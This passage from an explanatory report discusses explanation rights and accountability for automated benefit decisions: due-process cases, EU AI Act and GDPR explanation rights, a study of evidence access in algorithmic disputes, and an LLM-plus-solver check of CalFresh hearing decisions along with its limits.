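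This protection works only if the notice arrives and the agency waits for the result. Grant Bauserman, one of the Michigan plaintiffs, protested in time against a demand for $19,910. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund before it accepted that he had done nothing wrong. The court held that he and others could seek damages from the state for the alleged breach of due process. A first-time applicant, such as the mother, has no payment for the state to continue, so she must wait without benefits even if she is certain to win.

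### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an agency bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The agency must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right also covers decisions that are not fully automated, such as a caseworker's refusal that relies on a model's recommendation. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right. Claimants probably cannot use it until the rules on high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027.

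The GDPR entitles people subject to solely automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase the Court of Justice interpreted in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, in terms that let her understand which of her data mattered and how. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to give the information to the data-protection authority or the court, which would balance the competing interests.

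Such an explanation would be easy to write for the mother's claim, because the result depends only on whether the agency counts the extra shifts. It is much harder to write one for the output of a language model that compares a whole file with a policy manual. The model can produce a plausible reason for its output, but that reason may not describe how it reached that output.

An explanation also does not give a claimant the evidence. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions, 120 of which had ended. People who obtained at least some evidence about the system won or reached a substantial settlement in 101 of 109 cases, compared with one of 11 for those who obtained none. Stewart warns that selection almost certainly accounts for much of this difference, since lawyers pursue the cases where evidence exists. A single researcher coded all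 the cases and counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, although such claimants were likely to do better anyway.

Stewart's proposed remedy, which does not depend on those figures, is to let people change a system's inputs and see whether the result changes, without access to the code. With a rules engine, an agency could offer this cheaply, and the mother could rerun her own case without the extra shifts. This is riskier in a fraud-detection system, because people could use it to learn which false answers avoid suspicion. Stewart suggests that licensed representatives run the tests in high-risk areas.

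### Checking the stated reasons against the law

Even a clear explanation may rely on a rule that does not support the decision, and few applicants know the law well enough to notice. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla built a program to check for this in CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. OpenAI's o1 model translated the state's regulations into logical rules, each linked to its source, and then translated the agency's stated reason in the same way. A solver, which tests whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, compared the rules and the stated reason with the facts and the outcome. When they conflicted, it returned the provisions involved.

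Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla used a sample of 50 published hearing decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. They tested each decision twice, first as it stood and then with the outcome reversed. For example, they kept the reason "income exceeds the limit" but changed "not eligible" to "eligible". They report that the program separated consistent from inconsistent cases with 97.7% accuracy, and that its only errors concerned student status. It was worse at identifying the right provision, with F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranging from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship.

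The high accuracy comes from an easy test. Every inconsistent case was an artificial reversal, such as approving someone because her income is too high, and few agencies make that mistake. Real notices go wrong in subtler ways, such as using last year's limit or leaving out a deduction. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla say that the program can reveal violations in explanations that look reasonable to a reader, but the experiment did not test this on real defective notices. Each test case also depended on a single provision, whereas many real claims involve several.

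The original case files were not available, so the stated reasons came from hearing decisions, which cover only people who appealed. The same language model translated both the law and the explanation, so the same error in both translations could make them appear to agree. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla also acknowledge that the rules cannot capture discretion or open-ended legal standards.

In the San Diego case, which illustrates that last limit, the program correctly found that the man's income of $2,678.41 was above the income limit of $2,082, and so supported ending his benefits. But he had testified that his unemployment payments might stop that month, and California counts only income that is reasonably certain to continue. The program did not examine whether his payments met that standard, which was a question for the judge.

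An agency could still use a check of this kind before it sends a notice, to catch reasons that do not support the outcome. The check could in principle also detect an unlawful policy. A debt notice based on a yearly average should fail when checked against a statute that requires the income for each fortnight. But the encoded rules would have to come from the statute, and someone independent of the agency should verify them, because every Robodebt notice would have passed a check that encoded the designers' own instructions.
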